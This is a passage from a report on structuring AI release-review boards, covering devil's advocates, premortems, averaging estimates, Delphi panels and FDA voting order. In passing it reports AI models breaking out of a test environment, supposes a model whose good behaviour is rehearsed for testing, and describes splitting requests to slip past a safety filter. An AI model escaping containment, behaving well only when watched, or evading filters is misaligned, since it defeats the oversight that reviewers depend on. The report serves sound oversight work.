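Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, compared a genuine dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate. The group either didn't know the advocate's real opinion, knew that she privately disagreed with what she was arguing, or knew that she believed it. After eight rounds on a management problem, participants wrote down as many solutions as they could. None of the three advocates improved the number or quality of the solutions, while the genuine dissenter did. This is puzzling for the advocate who believed her case, because she used the same words as the genuine dissenter and everyone knew she meant them. She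 differed only in having been asked to play the part. Nemeth suggests that people engage less with someone playing a role because they can't hope to change that person's mind.

These experiments had no free discussion and no decision with a known right answer. A person can think about both sides and still reach the wrong verdict. Nemeth's finding about defensive thoughts comes from comparing devil's advocates with genuine dissenters, so it gives no reason to think an advocate is worse than no critic at all.

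Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) compared a consensus approach with two forms of assigned criticism, devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry, in which the opposing side also proposes a rival plan. They found that both techniques led to better recommendations than consensus, but members of consensus groups were more satisfied and more willing to accept the decision. Oxford University Press (2020) describes the same trade-off.

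In *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989) repeated the comparison with fast-track middle managers. Again, the groups with built-in criticism made better decisions but accepted them less, with no difference between dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy. Practice with the methods improved decisions and shortened meetings.

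Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, found that groups using either technique made better recommendations than their best member, a result known as strong synergy. Consensus groups did not reliably beat even their average member. Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis also supports assigned criticism, but Schulz-Hardt and colleagues point out that the benefit may come from giving the debate a structure rather than from dissent itself.

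Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013), in *Uncovering hidden profiles*, tested devil's advocacy in groups whose members held different facts. Groups with an advocate made better decisions than groups that discussed freely. The researchers warn that the gain may shrink when the shared facts are more misleading. That would fit the experiment described earlier, in which every member argued for an assigned candidate and the groups brought out more facts but made no better choices.

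*Productive conflict in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002) is probably the most useful comparison for a company because it tested both kinds of dissent in one experiment with 201 employees and managers. Some groups of three agreed beforehand and others were split, and some of each used a devil's advocate. The experiment measured whether groups looked mainly for information that supported their favoured option. Real disagreement prevented this one-sided searching better than an advocate did, partly by making members less confident. An advocate still had some effect, according to Frey and Schulz-Hardt (2001), who summarise several of these experiments.

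Assigned critics and genuine dissenters can also work together. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey, 2009), groups were less inclined to keep putting money into a losing course when members had started with different preferences and one of them also played devil's advocate. A board whose members already disagree can therefore still appoint a formal critic, although Nemeth's results suggest giving that job to someone other than the actual dissenter.

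### What an objection is worth

These findings conflict mostly because the studies make different comparisons. Discussion with assigned criticism usually works better than discussion without criticism, but worse than discussion with genuine dissent.

Probability explains part of the difference. Suppose that one safety argument in ten has a serious flaw, and that a reviewer who speaks only when convinced objects to 80% of the flawed arguments and 20% of the sound ones. Out of 100 arguments, the reviewer objects to 8 flawed ones and 18 sound ones:

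chance of a flaw after an objection = 8 ÷ (8 + 18) = 31%

In this example, when a genuine dissenter objects, the chance of a flaw rises from 10% to 30% before anyone has looked at the objection's content. A devil's advocate objects to all 100 cases, so the chance stays at 10%, and colleagues have to judge the objection on its content alone.

This can't explain why Nemeth's sincere advocate failed, since participants knew that she believed her case. But it does suggest that a board can safely use an appointed critic to raise points that others can check. Anyone can look up whether the tests ran on an older version of the model, so the critic's sincerity doesn't matter there. If the critic says instead that the model's good behaviour seems rehearsed, colleagues have little to go on except how far they trust the critic's judgement.

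The critic's manner matters too. *Structuring conflict in individual, face-to-face, and computer-mediated group decision making* (1995) compared an objective written critique with an emotional, carping one. People who read the objective critique made better decisions. Face-to-face groups given the carping critique considered the fewest alternatives, made the worst decisions and agreed in the fewest rounds of voting. A chair might easily mistake that quick agreement for a sign that the group had dealt with the criticism.

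### Imagining that the plan has failed

A premortem makes everyone a critic for a few minutes. Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*, describes how it works:

1. The team hears the plan.
2. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly.
3. Everyone spends a few minutes alone writing down every reason they can think of, especially the ones they would normally find impolitic to mention.
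4. Each person in turn, starting with the project manager, reads out one reason, until the group has recorded them all.
5. The project manager goes through the list afterwards and strengthens the plan.

Klein describes a project to give military planners new software for air campaigns. A team member who had said nothing during a long kickoff meeting pointed out in the premortem that one algorithm would take hours to run on laptops in the field. The developers had already built a faster version but had been reluctant to mention it.

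It's a good story, but Klein chose it, and he developed the method. He also writes that imagining an event has already happened improves people's ability to correctly identify reasons for it by 30%. In *The premortem*, Collins went back to the 1989 experiment behind this figure and found that people produced about 30% more reasons, but the experimenters did not assess whether the reasons were any good.

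Collins describes a 2010 experiment by Veinott and colleagues in which 178 students assessed a lockdown plan for an influenza outbreak. A premortem lowered their confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons or listing only cons. That is an improvement if the students were overconfident to begin with, but we can't tell whether they were from the confidence ratings alone.

Gallop and Bischoff (2016) ran the test closest to a hazard workshop. They put 101 experienced programme managers and engineers into teams of four to six and gave them 45 minutes to find the risks of fitting a torpedo with a new kind of fuse. Teams using a premortem found more risks that an expert panel rated both creative and plausible than teams that brainstormed. The premortem teams also caught more of the serious surprises that the planners of the historical project had missed. But ordinary brainstorming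 is an easy method to beat, and a premortem begins with silent writing, which might have produced much of the gain on its own.

*Improving Planning*, a thesis with three premortem experiments, compared the method with stronger alternatives and found mixed results. In field exercises, 52 army cadets working in teams committed fewer fouls, fixated less and took no longer when they used a premortem instead of the standard military procedure. Among 72 people assessing a plan for an engineering task, a premortem produced no more reasons for failure than asking for the worst case. In the final experiment, with 82 people and an unfamiliar plan, it produced more.

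People who use premortems at work tend to like them. EFCOG, a group of contractors to the US Department of Energy, reviewed almost eight years of use and reported that teams identified up to 60 risks, with ways of handling them, in about half a day. In testimony published by the Atlantic Council, witnesses said that a Pentagon red team learned something new from a premortem in each of a couple of dozen reviews. Neither source shows what the same people would have found by another method.

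For a release review, the leader could ask everyone to imagine that the model came out six months ago and contributed to a disaster, and to write down how it happened. This works well for identifying hazards and takes very little time. It is a poor way to estimate how likely the disaster is, because everyone has just spent several minutes picturing it in detail. A board that wants an estimate should get it separately.

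### Why people keep objections to themselves

Dissent helps a group only if it is voiced. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite research suggesting that members of organisations often withhold differing views because they face barriers to communication, worry about how others will judge them, or feel pressure to conform.

Much of that pressure comes from unanimity. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth says that one person who challenges the majority frees others to do so, even if the challenger is wrong. The classic evidence comes from Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, in which people judged the length of lines after several of his assistants had all given the same wrong answer aloud. Participants went along with the wrong answer about a third of the time, but far less often when one assistant disagreed with the others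 or when they could write their own answers down privately.

Rank adds to the pressure, as it did for the bomber gunners who had the right answer but couldn't get their crews to adopt it. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues describe a 1998 experiment by Larson, Foster-Fishman and Franz that compared directive leaders with participative ones, who draw out the members' views. Groups made better decisions under participative leaders when the leader's information pointed to the wrong option. Perhaps a directive leader discourages the objections that would correct the mistake, though the experiment didn't test this directly.

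If the chair is right, holding back an opinion may deprive the group of useful guidance. But a chair can't know beforehand whether his or her information is misleading, as it is in a hidden profile, so it is safer to ask for objections first and give an opinion late. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues also cite a 2001 experiment by Postmes, Spears and Cihangir, in which groups with a norm of critical discussion made better decisions on hidden profiles.

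Experiments reveal less about fear of real consequences, since participants don't risk their jobs by disagreeing with a fellow student. A member of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group who has objected to two launches might reasonably wonder whether leadership will renew the appointment. Longer, non-renewable terms would remove that worry, but they would also keep a poor member in place longer.

Anonymity is the obvious remedy, but there is less direct evidence for it than one might expect. In the 1995 experiment on carping critics, groups that worked by computer considered more alternatives than face-to-face groups. But people who type also don't have to wait their turn, so the gain may not come from feeling less exposed. Asch's private answers are better evidence, although he tested whether people would report what they could plainly see. That is easier than defending a suspicion about an AI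 model.

Anonymity is also hard to achieve on a small board. If only one member ran the biology tests, everyone will know who wrote an objection about them. If Nemeth is right that people respond to someone who visibly stands by a view, an unsigned objection loses some of its effect. A board could collect objections without names and ask whether anyone wants to argue for one in person. If nobody does, someone should still have to answer it in writing.

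### What dissent costs

The divided groups in the pilot experiment took about 70% longer to decide. The extra time hardly matters when a board decides on a major release, but it would not be worth it for staff who have 30 minutes to judge whether a security alarm is false.

Conflict can also turn personal. Waddell and colleagues found more personal friction in the groups with a devil's advocate, and fear that it could make the decision harder to carry out. They recommend the technique only for teams that are already used to constructive criticism. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) cite field studies in which teams with more conflict performed worse and were less satisfied, though it is hard to tell from such studies whether the conflict caused these problems or resulted from them. They also note that low levels of conflict may help.

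Lower acceptance is a more awkward problem for an AI developer, because engineers who think a critic forced a safeguard on them may build it grudgingly. But a board shouldn't treat its members' satisfaction as a measure of decision quality. Members of consensus groups were the most satisfied and made the worst decisions, much like the brainstormers who were pleased with choices no better than average.

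Token opposition is the drawback that a developer is least likely to notice. Business Standard's *Creating contrarian teams*, an extract from a book on group decisions, argues that devil's advocates often give up too early because they gain little by pressing an unpopular case. The exercise then becomes a formality, but the minutes will still record that the review board heard the case against release, which may reassure a board of directors or a regulator more than it should.

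### A standing critic team, and members who already disagree

A permanent team of critics, such as Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team, falls between an appointed advocate and a genuine dissenter. Its members are assigned to find weaknesses, but they can come to believe that the ones they find are real. They also have time to read logs and run tests, unlike a colleague given the role at the start of a meeting. This makes them more likely to raise objections that others can check, for which the critic's sincerity matters least.

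The team should be free to report that it found nothing serious. If it must always object, its objections become as uninformative as the devil's advocate's in the calculation above. It could also mark whether its members believe each objection or raised it only for completeness. The developer can then count, after a year, how often a believed objection led to a new test or a changed safeguard. If none did, reading a few of those objections should show whether the safety arguments were strong or the developer ignored them.

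Business Standard's extract recommends giving roles to experts with different knowledge over appointing artificial dissenters. The Catholic Church created the office of devil's advocate in 1587 to argue against candidates for sainthood, and abolished the traditional post in 1983. According to Spirituality & Health, when the Church considered Mother Teresa, it invited the journalist Christopher Hitchens, who had publicly called her a fraud, listened to him, and decided that his argument was irrelevant. An AI developer could also invite a known outside critic. Even if reviewers rejected the critic's argument, they would have a reason on record.

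Choosing board members who already disagree has the best experimental support, and it raises the chance that someone on the board is right. If 11% of people would prefer the best option on partial evidence, as in the pilot pretest, a random group of three has about a 30% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.89³). A group of six has about a 50% chance, but one person may find it harder to speak up against five others than against two.

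It is hard to know before a review who will disagree. Asking members to state their preferences early would harm the discussion. A developer can instead look at how people judged earlier models, and include on the board someone who wanted to delay the last release and someone who thought a delay was pointless. Neither has to give a view on the new model until the facts have been shared.

McIntyre, Hales and Moon (2026), in *Who Plays Devil's Advocate?*, developed a 26-item questionnaire that measures how inclined people are to dissent. A high score would be a poor basis for choosing a critic, because a person who disagrees with everything is nearly as uninformative as one who has been told to disagree. The board needs people who have reached a different conclusion about the models and would change their minds if the evidence changed.

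## Estimating likelihood and severity with averages, Delphi and discussion

After a board has shared its facts and heard the objections, it still has to estimate numerically how many attacks will get past the filter, how likely someone is to use the model to hurt people, and how many people they would hurt. Members will give different estimates. The board can average them, let members revise after seeing one another's numbers, or have members talk until everyone settles on one figure. Averaging has the firmest support, because part of its benefit follows from arithmetic alone.

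### Why an average helps

In the invented example near the start, four reviewers privately guessed that 5, 10, 25 and 40 of 100 test attacks would get past a safeguard. The average guess was 20 and the true number was 22. The squared errors of the guesses are 289, 144, 9 and 324, with a mean of 191.5. Their squared distances from the average guess are 225, 100, 25 and 400, with a mean of 187.5. The difference between the two means is 4, which is the squared error of the average guess, (22 − 20)².

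The same thing happens with any set of estimates:

squared error of the average = mean squared error of the individuals − spread

The spread is the mean squared difference between the estimates and their average. To derive the equation, we split each person's error into the difference between their estimate and the average, plus the difference between the average and the truth. Squaring this sum gives two squares and a cross term. The cross term vanishes when we take the mean over everyone, because differences from an average add up to zero. The spread can't be negative, so the squared error of the average is never larger than the mean squared error of the individual estimates.

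Disagreement helps when people's estimates fall on both sides of the truth, so wild disagreement would not necessarily help a board. A fifth reviewer who guessed 95 would increase both the spread and the individual errors, and would move the average from 20 to 35, which is much worse.

The equation also shows how a discussion can seem more useful than it was. Suppose the four reviewers talk and all agree on 20. The mean squared error of their individual estimates falls from 191.5 to 4, but the board could have reached the same 20 without a meeting by averaging their original estimates. Researchers would report a large improvement if they scored the individual estimates, but none if they scored the group's. This probably explains some of the conflicting findings below.

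### Errors that members share

Averaging cancels errors only if people make different ones. Suppose that each person's error has variance s², and that the errors of any two people have correlation r. The variance of an average of n people is then:

variance of the average = s²[r + (1 − r)/n]

The formula comes from adding n variances of s² and n(n − 1) covariances of rs², then dividing by n². With r = 0 it reduces to s²/n. Otherwise, adding people shrinks the second term but not the first. For eight people with r = 0.5, the variance is 0.5625s², the same as for about 1.8 independent people (1 ÷ 0.5625).

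| Correlation between errors | 4 people are worth | 8 people | 16 people | Any number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 8 | 16 | no limit |
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 4 | at most 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 1.9 | at most 2 |

Four people with a correlation of 0.2 are therefore worth more than a crowd of any size with a correlation of 0.5. Nobody has measured this correlation for a board that reviews AI models, but members who have just read the same risk assessment are unlikely to have a low one. An organiser can lower it by collecting estimates before circulating the assessment, or by choosing members who rely on different evidence.

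Adding members also can't remove a bias they all share. If every member underestimates how much good tools improve a model, the average estimate will be too low whatever the size of the board.

### Which average to take

The usual average can do badly when a few guesses are enormous. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, asked 144 students in Zurich for quantities such as the number of murders in Switzerland in 2006. The answer was 198. The ordinary mean of the first guesses was 838, while the median was 170 and the geometric mean was 174. (The geometric mean averages the logarithms of the guesses and converts the result back, so that a guess ten times too high cancels one ten times too low.)

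Estimates of rare disasters also tend to vary by factors of ten. If four members put the chance of a disaster at 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 10%, the ordinary mean is 2.8%, the median 0.55% and the geometric mean 0.32%. A board could find the risk acceptable or unacceptable depending on which of these it used.

The median or the geometric mean suits the Swiss murder figures better than the ordinary mean, because the highest guesses were mistakes. But in a release review, the member with the highest estimate, say 10%, may be the only one who has read the logs. If the board thinks each member is equally likely to have the right probability, the ordinary mean is the correct way to combine their estimates. The board should choose the rule before anyone sees the estimates and, whichever rule it chooses, ask the members with the highest and lowest estimates for their reasons.

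### A Delphi study, round by round

The four reviewers could also answer the question about the safeguard in a Delphi study, the repeated anonymous survey described earlier.

Before the first round, the organiser writes a question that can be read only one way, such as "How many of the red team's next 100 attacks will produce a usable answer?" A vaguer question such as "How safe is the filter?" would lead members to estimate different things.

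In the first round, each member privately gives a number and a reason. The four reviewers again say 5, 10, 25 and 40. The organiser then sends everybody the anonymous results, and members answer again.

Suppose that the feedback consists only of the average, 20, and that every member moves halfway towards it. The second-round estimates are 12.5, 15, 22.5 and 30. The variance has fallen by three-quarters, but the average is still 20 and so is no more accurate. It can improve only if members move by different amounts, as when those who know more move less. If the reviewer who said 25 has watched the filter at work and keeps that estimate while the others move halfway, the average rises slightly, to 20.6.

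Reasons give members something better to respond to. For example, the reviewer who said 40 might explain that the filter reads one message at a time, so an attacker can split a request across several. The others can check this and raise their estimates if it is true. If it is false, they can say so in their comments, and the first reviewer can lower their estimate in the next round.

The organiser repeats the process until the answers stop changing much, then takes the mean or median. Members' answers usually count equally, but some panels give more weight to people who have done well on earlier questions (Bolger, Rowe and colleagues, 2023, *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*). An AI developer could use its red-team results to build up a record of how well each member has done.

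The limited evidence on feedback favours including reasons. *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy* (Gürçay, Mellers and Baron, 2014) cites a 2005 study by Rowe, Wright and McColl in which feedback improved accuracy whether it consisted of statistics or arguments. It also cites a 1974 experiment by Best in which a Delphi group that received statistics and reasons was more accurate than one that received only statistics.

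More revision is not necessarily better, either. Bolger and colleagues call a revision that brings someone closer to the truth "virtuous opinion change." In their forecasting experiment, group size affected how likely people were to change their minds, but not how much their forecasts improved.

Anonymity removes only some of the pressure to conform. Bolger and Wright, in *Improving the Delphi process*, argue that panellists still feel drawn towards the consensus and may mistake a colleague's confidence for expertise when it only reflects status. Organisers should therefore be wary of feedback that consists of a median and a note on who falls outside the normal range. Showing every estimate with its reason gives panellists with outlying estimates a fairer hearing.

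### Delphi, structured meetings and ordinary meetings

*The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool* (Rowe and Wright, 1999) reviewed studies that had compared Delphi with other methods. Delphi did better than averages of individuals' separate answers in 12 studies, worse in two and the same in two. It did better than interacting groups in five studies, worse in one and the same in two. The review found no consistent evidence that Delphi was better than other structured procedures.

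Graefe and Armstrong removed two studies that had not measured accuracy on numerical questions, which cut Delphi's lead over interacting groups to three studies against one, too few to support a firm preference. Rowe and Wright also warn that the laboratory version of Delphi differs in important ways from the original concept. According to the *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique*, which accompanied their review, the few validation studies often leave out the relevant conditions, so it is hard to tell which features make Delphi accurate.

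The other main candidate is a structured meeting in which participants estimate privately, discuss, and estimate privately again. Gustafson and colleagues found this format more accurate than both Delphi and ordinary meetings in a 1973 experiment. Fischer found no differences in 1981, and Boje and Murnighan found none between Delphi and the structured meeting in 1982.

People often cite Van de Ven and Delbecq's 1974 experiment, but it provides little evidence about estimates because its participants worked on a problem that called for ideas. It compared Delphi and ordinary meetings with the nominal group technique, which Van de Ven and Delbecq had developed. According to Graefe and Armstrong's summary, people who used the nominal group technique were the most satisfied, and satisfaction was about equal for the other two methods. Gürçay and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that Delphi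 leads to better decisions than uncontrolled discussion on controversial and emotional problems. A release review can be both controversial and emotional, but a longer or better list of ideas doesn't show that a group can put a probability on any of them.

Graefe and Armstrong's own experiment is more useful here because it compared four methods on the same numerical questions. They assigned 227 students at the University of Pennsylvania to 44 groups, 11 for each method. The answers to all ten questions were percentages. For example, they told students that 4.1% of Americans were 65 or older in 1900 and asked for the percentage in 2000. The most accurate groups earned extra money.

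The researchers tested a prediction market as well as ordinary meetings, structured meetings and Delphi. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out according to the true answer, and the final price serves as the group's estimate.

| Method | Average error, in percentage points | Compared with an ordinary meeting, over ten questions |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 5.62 | Better on two, no clear difference on eight |
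| Structured meeting | 5.92 | Better on one, worse on one, no clear difference on eight |
| Prediction market | 7.07 | Worse on three, no clear difference on seven |
| Ordinary meeting | 7.21 | |

Overall, the differences between the four methods were not statistically significant. Delphi's average error was 22% smaller than that of ordinary meetings, which would be a useful improvement if real, but 11 groups per method are too few to tell. Before the experiment, Graefe and Armstrong asked eight experts for predictions, and none expected ordinary meetings to do better than any of the structured methods.

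Across the ten questions, only Delphi was significantly more accurate than a simple average of the estimates students made before any exchange, and the gain was modest. On questions like these, a developer with no time for a meeting can collect estimates by email and average them with little loss of accuracy.

Graefe and Armstrong deliberately chose a task without distributed knowledge, so nobody in a group was likely to know something decisive that the others didn't. Their results show how well each method combines similar guesses, but not how well it would work in a hidden profile. They expect structured methods to have a larger advantage when members have new information to share, and ordinary meetings to do worse when some members outrank others, but they didn't test either prediction.

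Students rated the structured meeting most favourably on seven of eight measures, including cooperation, satisfaction and whether the time was well spent. Ordinary meetings came second on six measures, and prediction markets came last on six. Members of Delphi groups reported the most disagreement but the most confidence in their group's answers, while members of ordinary meetings reported the least confidence.

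The disagreement that Delphi reveals can be useful to a review board. An executive who has to approve a release should know when members' estimates run from 1% to 30%, and an ordinary meeting that agrees on "about 5%" hides that range.

The problems with prediction markets would probably be worse at an AI developer. Green, Armstrong and Graefe (2007), in *Methods to Elicit Forecasts from Groups*, note that markets need many participants and clear outcomes, make confidentiality hard to maintain, and can be manipulated. A contract on whether a model will contribute to a mass-casualty attack within five years would settle too late to inform the release decision. A contract on whether the red team will break a filter by Friday would be more sensible.

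People may also distrust a market's estimate. *Prediction Markets versus Alternative Methods* (Graefe, 2009) describes a related experiment in which participants received an estimate as advice. They discounted it more often when it came from a market than from other methods, which made them less accurate.

### Closer together, but closer to the truth?

Delphi depends on people improving their estimates when they see other people's. Lorenz and colleagues tested this with the Zurich students. Groups of 12 answered each question five times and were paid for every answer close to the truth. Between answers, some saw the group's average, some saw everyone's estimates, and some saw neither. They couldn't talk or give reasons.

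Seeing other people's estimates made the students' answers converge, but did not significantly reduce the error of the group's combined estimate. The true value, which had been near the middle of the range of answers, ended up closer to its edge, and the students became more confident than those who saw no other estimates. A panel's agreement and confidence can therefore mislead anyone who relies on it. For example, a board whose private estimates ran from 0.1% to 20% might report a range of 1% to 3% after two rounds, and believe it more firmly, without having gained any new information.

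Gürçay and colleagues reanalysed the same data with different tests and a different measure of accuracy, and concluded that seeing other estimates had helped. Both conclusions could be right, because they mainly compared the errors of individuals, which fall whenever estimates move closer to an unchanged average, while Lorenz and colleagues measured the accuracy of the group.

Bunching alone can't explain the gains in some other experiments. Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát (2020), in *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence*, describe a 2017 experiment, also led by Becker, in which people again saw only numbers. In groups where everyone had equally many contacts, the average moved towards the truth because accurate people revised their estimates least and the others moved towards them. When everybody watched one central person, the result depended on whether that person's estimate was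 on the same side of the average as the truth.

The evidence closest to a risk review comes from medicine. In *Experimental evidence for structured information–sharing networks reducing medical errors* (2023), Centola, Becker and colleagues recruited 2,941 clinicians through a mobile app and gave them written cases. Each case had three two-minute rounds. In each round, clinicians estimated a risk to the patient, such as the chance of a major cardiac event within six weeks, and recommended a treatment. Between rounds, clinicians in the network groups saw the average risk estimate of four anonymous colleagues. Clinicians in the control groups answered again without seeing anyone else's estimates.

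On a scale where 100% is perfect, accuracy rose from 76.3% to 81.3% in the network groups and from 76.8% to 79.3% in the control groups. So about half the improvement came from taking a second look, which a developer could get by emailing reviewers to ask them to reconsider their estimates. The other half probably came from seeing colleagues' estimates. The least accurate quarter of clinicians gained 14.5 points more in the networks than in the control groups. The most accurate quarter did not get worse, though they should have if everyone had simply drifted towards the average. The networks also improved treatment recommendations, although clinicians never saw what their colleagues had recommended.

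These were professionals judging the probability of harm, so the results deserve more weight for a review board than students' guesses about Swiss crime. But nearly all the cases had answers in published medical guidelines, and some clinicians presumably knew them. A review board estimating the risk of a new kind of AI model may have no member who knows the answer, and so no accurate estimate for the others to move towards.

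Accurate people can't be counted on to hold firm either. In a larger experiment by Becker and colleagues, seeing other people's numbers improved the average in only 45% of 100 groups, no better than chance. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* proposes drawing on the people who resist influence, since a biased crowd otherwise converges on its bias. A developer could check its own records to see whether members who hold their first estimates usually turn out to be right. If they do, an organiser has some reason to give them more weight, but they may also just be stubborn.

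### Estimate, discuss, estimate again

When people make private estimates before and after a discussion, they can exchange reasons in real time, and there is a record of what each person thought beforehand. Gürçay and colleagues tested this with students who answered 16 questions. In the discussion conditions, students in groups of eight to ten first estimated alone, then saw one another's estimates and confidence ratings, chatted online for 90 seconds, and estimated again. Second estimates were significantly better than first ones on 12 of the 16 questions. One question asked for the Earth's circumference, which is 24,901 miles. Students in one condition had a median error of 20,500 miles before the chat and about 7,100 after it. A control group that answered twice without talking didn't improve on any question.

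The best-informed students generally changed their estimates less than the others, and the worst-informed changed theirs more. Even so, on every question the groups' second-round estimates were less accurate than the best member's first guess. This is a harsh standard, because in a group of eight to ten people somebody will be close by luck. The estimates of how many Americans have a pet did not improve at all.

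Free discussion doesn't give everyone equal influence, however. Becker and colleagues compared 100 chat groups of 20 people with 100 groups of the same size that exchanged only numbers. The chat groups had three minutes to discuss one question. The average estimate moved closer to the truth in 54% of them, so discussion seemed to help little overall. But its effect depended on how many people's initial estimates were on the same side of the average as the truth.

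Suppose eight reviewers guess 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 12 and 40. The average is 10 and six of the guesses are below it, so whoever talks most will probably pull the group's estimate down. That moves the estimate toward the truth if the true value is 6, but away from it if the true value is 15.

The experiment followed this pattern. Discussion improved the average in 69% of groups when most members were on the truth's side, and in 40% when most were not. Groups also improved more often when their most talkative member was on the truth's side, but talkative people were hardly more accurate than quiet ones.

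A safety review has most reason to fear the case where most members underestimate a risk and one or two see it. The board can't know beforehand that it is in this situation. In older experiments that Becker and colleagues reanalysed, exchanging only numbers did clearly better than discussion in such cases, but in their new experiment both formats did about equally badly. Becker and colleagues recommend making sure that all members contribute equally. A chair can at least give each person the same two minutes before the discussion opens.

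Concentrating influence in one or a few members can sometimes make a group's estimate more accurate. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people and found that it tended to help when the first estimates had a long tail of very high guesses. Those guesses pull the mean far from the truth, and giving a typical member more weight reduces their effect. A board could probably get much of this protection by using the median, which doesn't depend on the most influential member being typical.

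### What 272 experts estimated about AI risk

Researchers have also used Delphi to estimate the risks of AI. The largest recent example is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks. Each expert rated the severity of risks only in areas where they had relevant knowledge, so the number of raters ranged from 34 to 163. Even the smallest of these groups was about twice the size of Anthropic's survey of 16 staff members.

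In the first round, in September 2025, experts distributed 100 percentage points across five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic, and could add their reasons. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy. Experts gave one set of estimates assuming that organisations and governments would carry on as before, and another assuming pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

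In October, participants received histograms of everybody's answers, anonymous comments and summaries of those comments, and could revise their own answers. The researchers repeated this in November with the new results. All three rounds were finished by 214 people (79%).

| Risk | Mean severity, from 1 to 5 | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 if nothing changes | With pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|---|
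| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

These had the highest mean severity of the 24 risks, and their means are nearly identical. Their chances of catastrophe differ, which a mean severity can hide. Suppose one reviewer splits 100 points across the five severity levels as 60, 25, 10, 4 and 1, and another splits them as 80, 2, 5, 3 and 10. Both have a mean severity of 1.61, but the first sees a 1% chance of catastrophe and the second 10%. A review board that scores severity from 1 to 5 and averages the scores would record that the two agree. It could instead use Saeri and colleagues' 100-point format, which takes a minute to fill in and keeps likelihood and severity together.

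The experts' median expected harm clustered around the middle level, "substantial", but they disagreed most sharply about the probability of the worst outcomes, especially for risks such as misalignment that have no historical record. The published interval for dangerous capabilities, 16.9% to 26.4%, is much narrower than the spread of their estimates because it describes uncertainty about the panel's average.

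The range also does not show where the true risk probably lies. The experts read many of the same reports, so their errors may be correlated. With a correlation of even 0.2, the whole panel would be no more informative than five independent people. Saeri and colleagues say that the figures summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies.

The main article reports final estimates but gives no figures for how far they changed between rounds, so readers can't tell from it whether the feedback brought in new arguments, pulled people towards the middle or had no effect. In later rounds, the survey also filled in each person's earlier answers, which saved experts a lot of work but made it easier to leave an answer alone than to reconsider it. The data are public, so somebody could work out who changed their estimates and in which direction.

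The estimates may be too high because some experts nominated themselves, people who study a risk may worry about it more than others do, and the experts had no known forecasting record. Saeri and colleagues cite research in which specialists gave much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) did.

The article also compares its results with forecasting platforms and finds them broadly consistent "within an order of magnitude". This is weak reassurance because the article's main benchmark is a 10% chance, and an estimate ten times lower would be 1%. The panel might well give higher figures for some risks today, because it answered before OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment and before the company rated Astra as Critical for cybersecurity.

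The questions were also less precise than the percentages suggest. One expert may have imagined a million deaths and another $100 billion in losses. "Pragmatic" efforts could mean anything from better filters to new laws. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept this description short for fear that details would anchor people's answers, and they acknowledge that this added noise. A review board has less of this problem because it can ask about one model, one release plan and one kind of harm.

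More rounds would probably not have settled the disagreement about catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues suggest trying adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out who is right. On a review board, the chair could ask the members with the highest and lowest estimates to agree on a test whose result would change both their minds, and the company could run it before release.

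## Taking the decision by ballot, consensus or executive choice

After a board has discussed the facts and collected estimates, somebody has to turn its members' views into a decision, and doing this badly can waste a good discussion. Members who vote in turn may follow those who voted before them. A chair who says "I think we're broadly comfortable" may be describing mainly his own view, and anyone who disagrees then has to contradict both him and a supposed consensus. A board that split five to four may tell the chief executive only that it recommends release.

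The last kind of loss contributed to the destruction of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, warned that rubber seals might fail in the cold, and the company advised against launching. NASA officials challenged the advice. Four Thiokol managers then conferred among themselves and reversed it, although the engineers still objected. The presidential commission on the accident found that the people who made the final launch decision did not know about the engineers' opposition.

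### Voting in turn and voting at once

Most of the evidence on voting order comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). When the FDA finds a new drug or medical device hard to judge, it may consult a committee of outside experts. The committee usually spends a day hearing and discussing evidence, then votes on set questions, such as whether the benefits outweigh the risks. It advises the FDA, which makes the decision, much as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group advises the company's leadership.

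Until the summer of 2007, members of FDA advisory committees voted aloud in turn and could comment as they voted. Urfalino and Costa (2010), in *Public and Oral Voting in FDA's Advisory Committees*, read the transcripts and found members who plainly followed others. In 2003, a committee had to say whether it could rule out a side effect of the lung drug Ariflo as a safety concern. One member thought the right answer was no, with caveats, but voted yes "to go along with what I have heard here so far", and the official result was twelve to none for yes.

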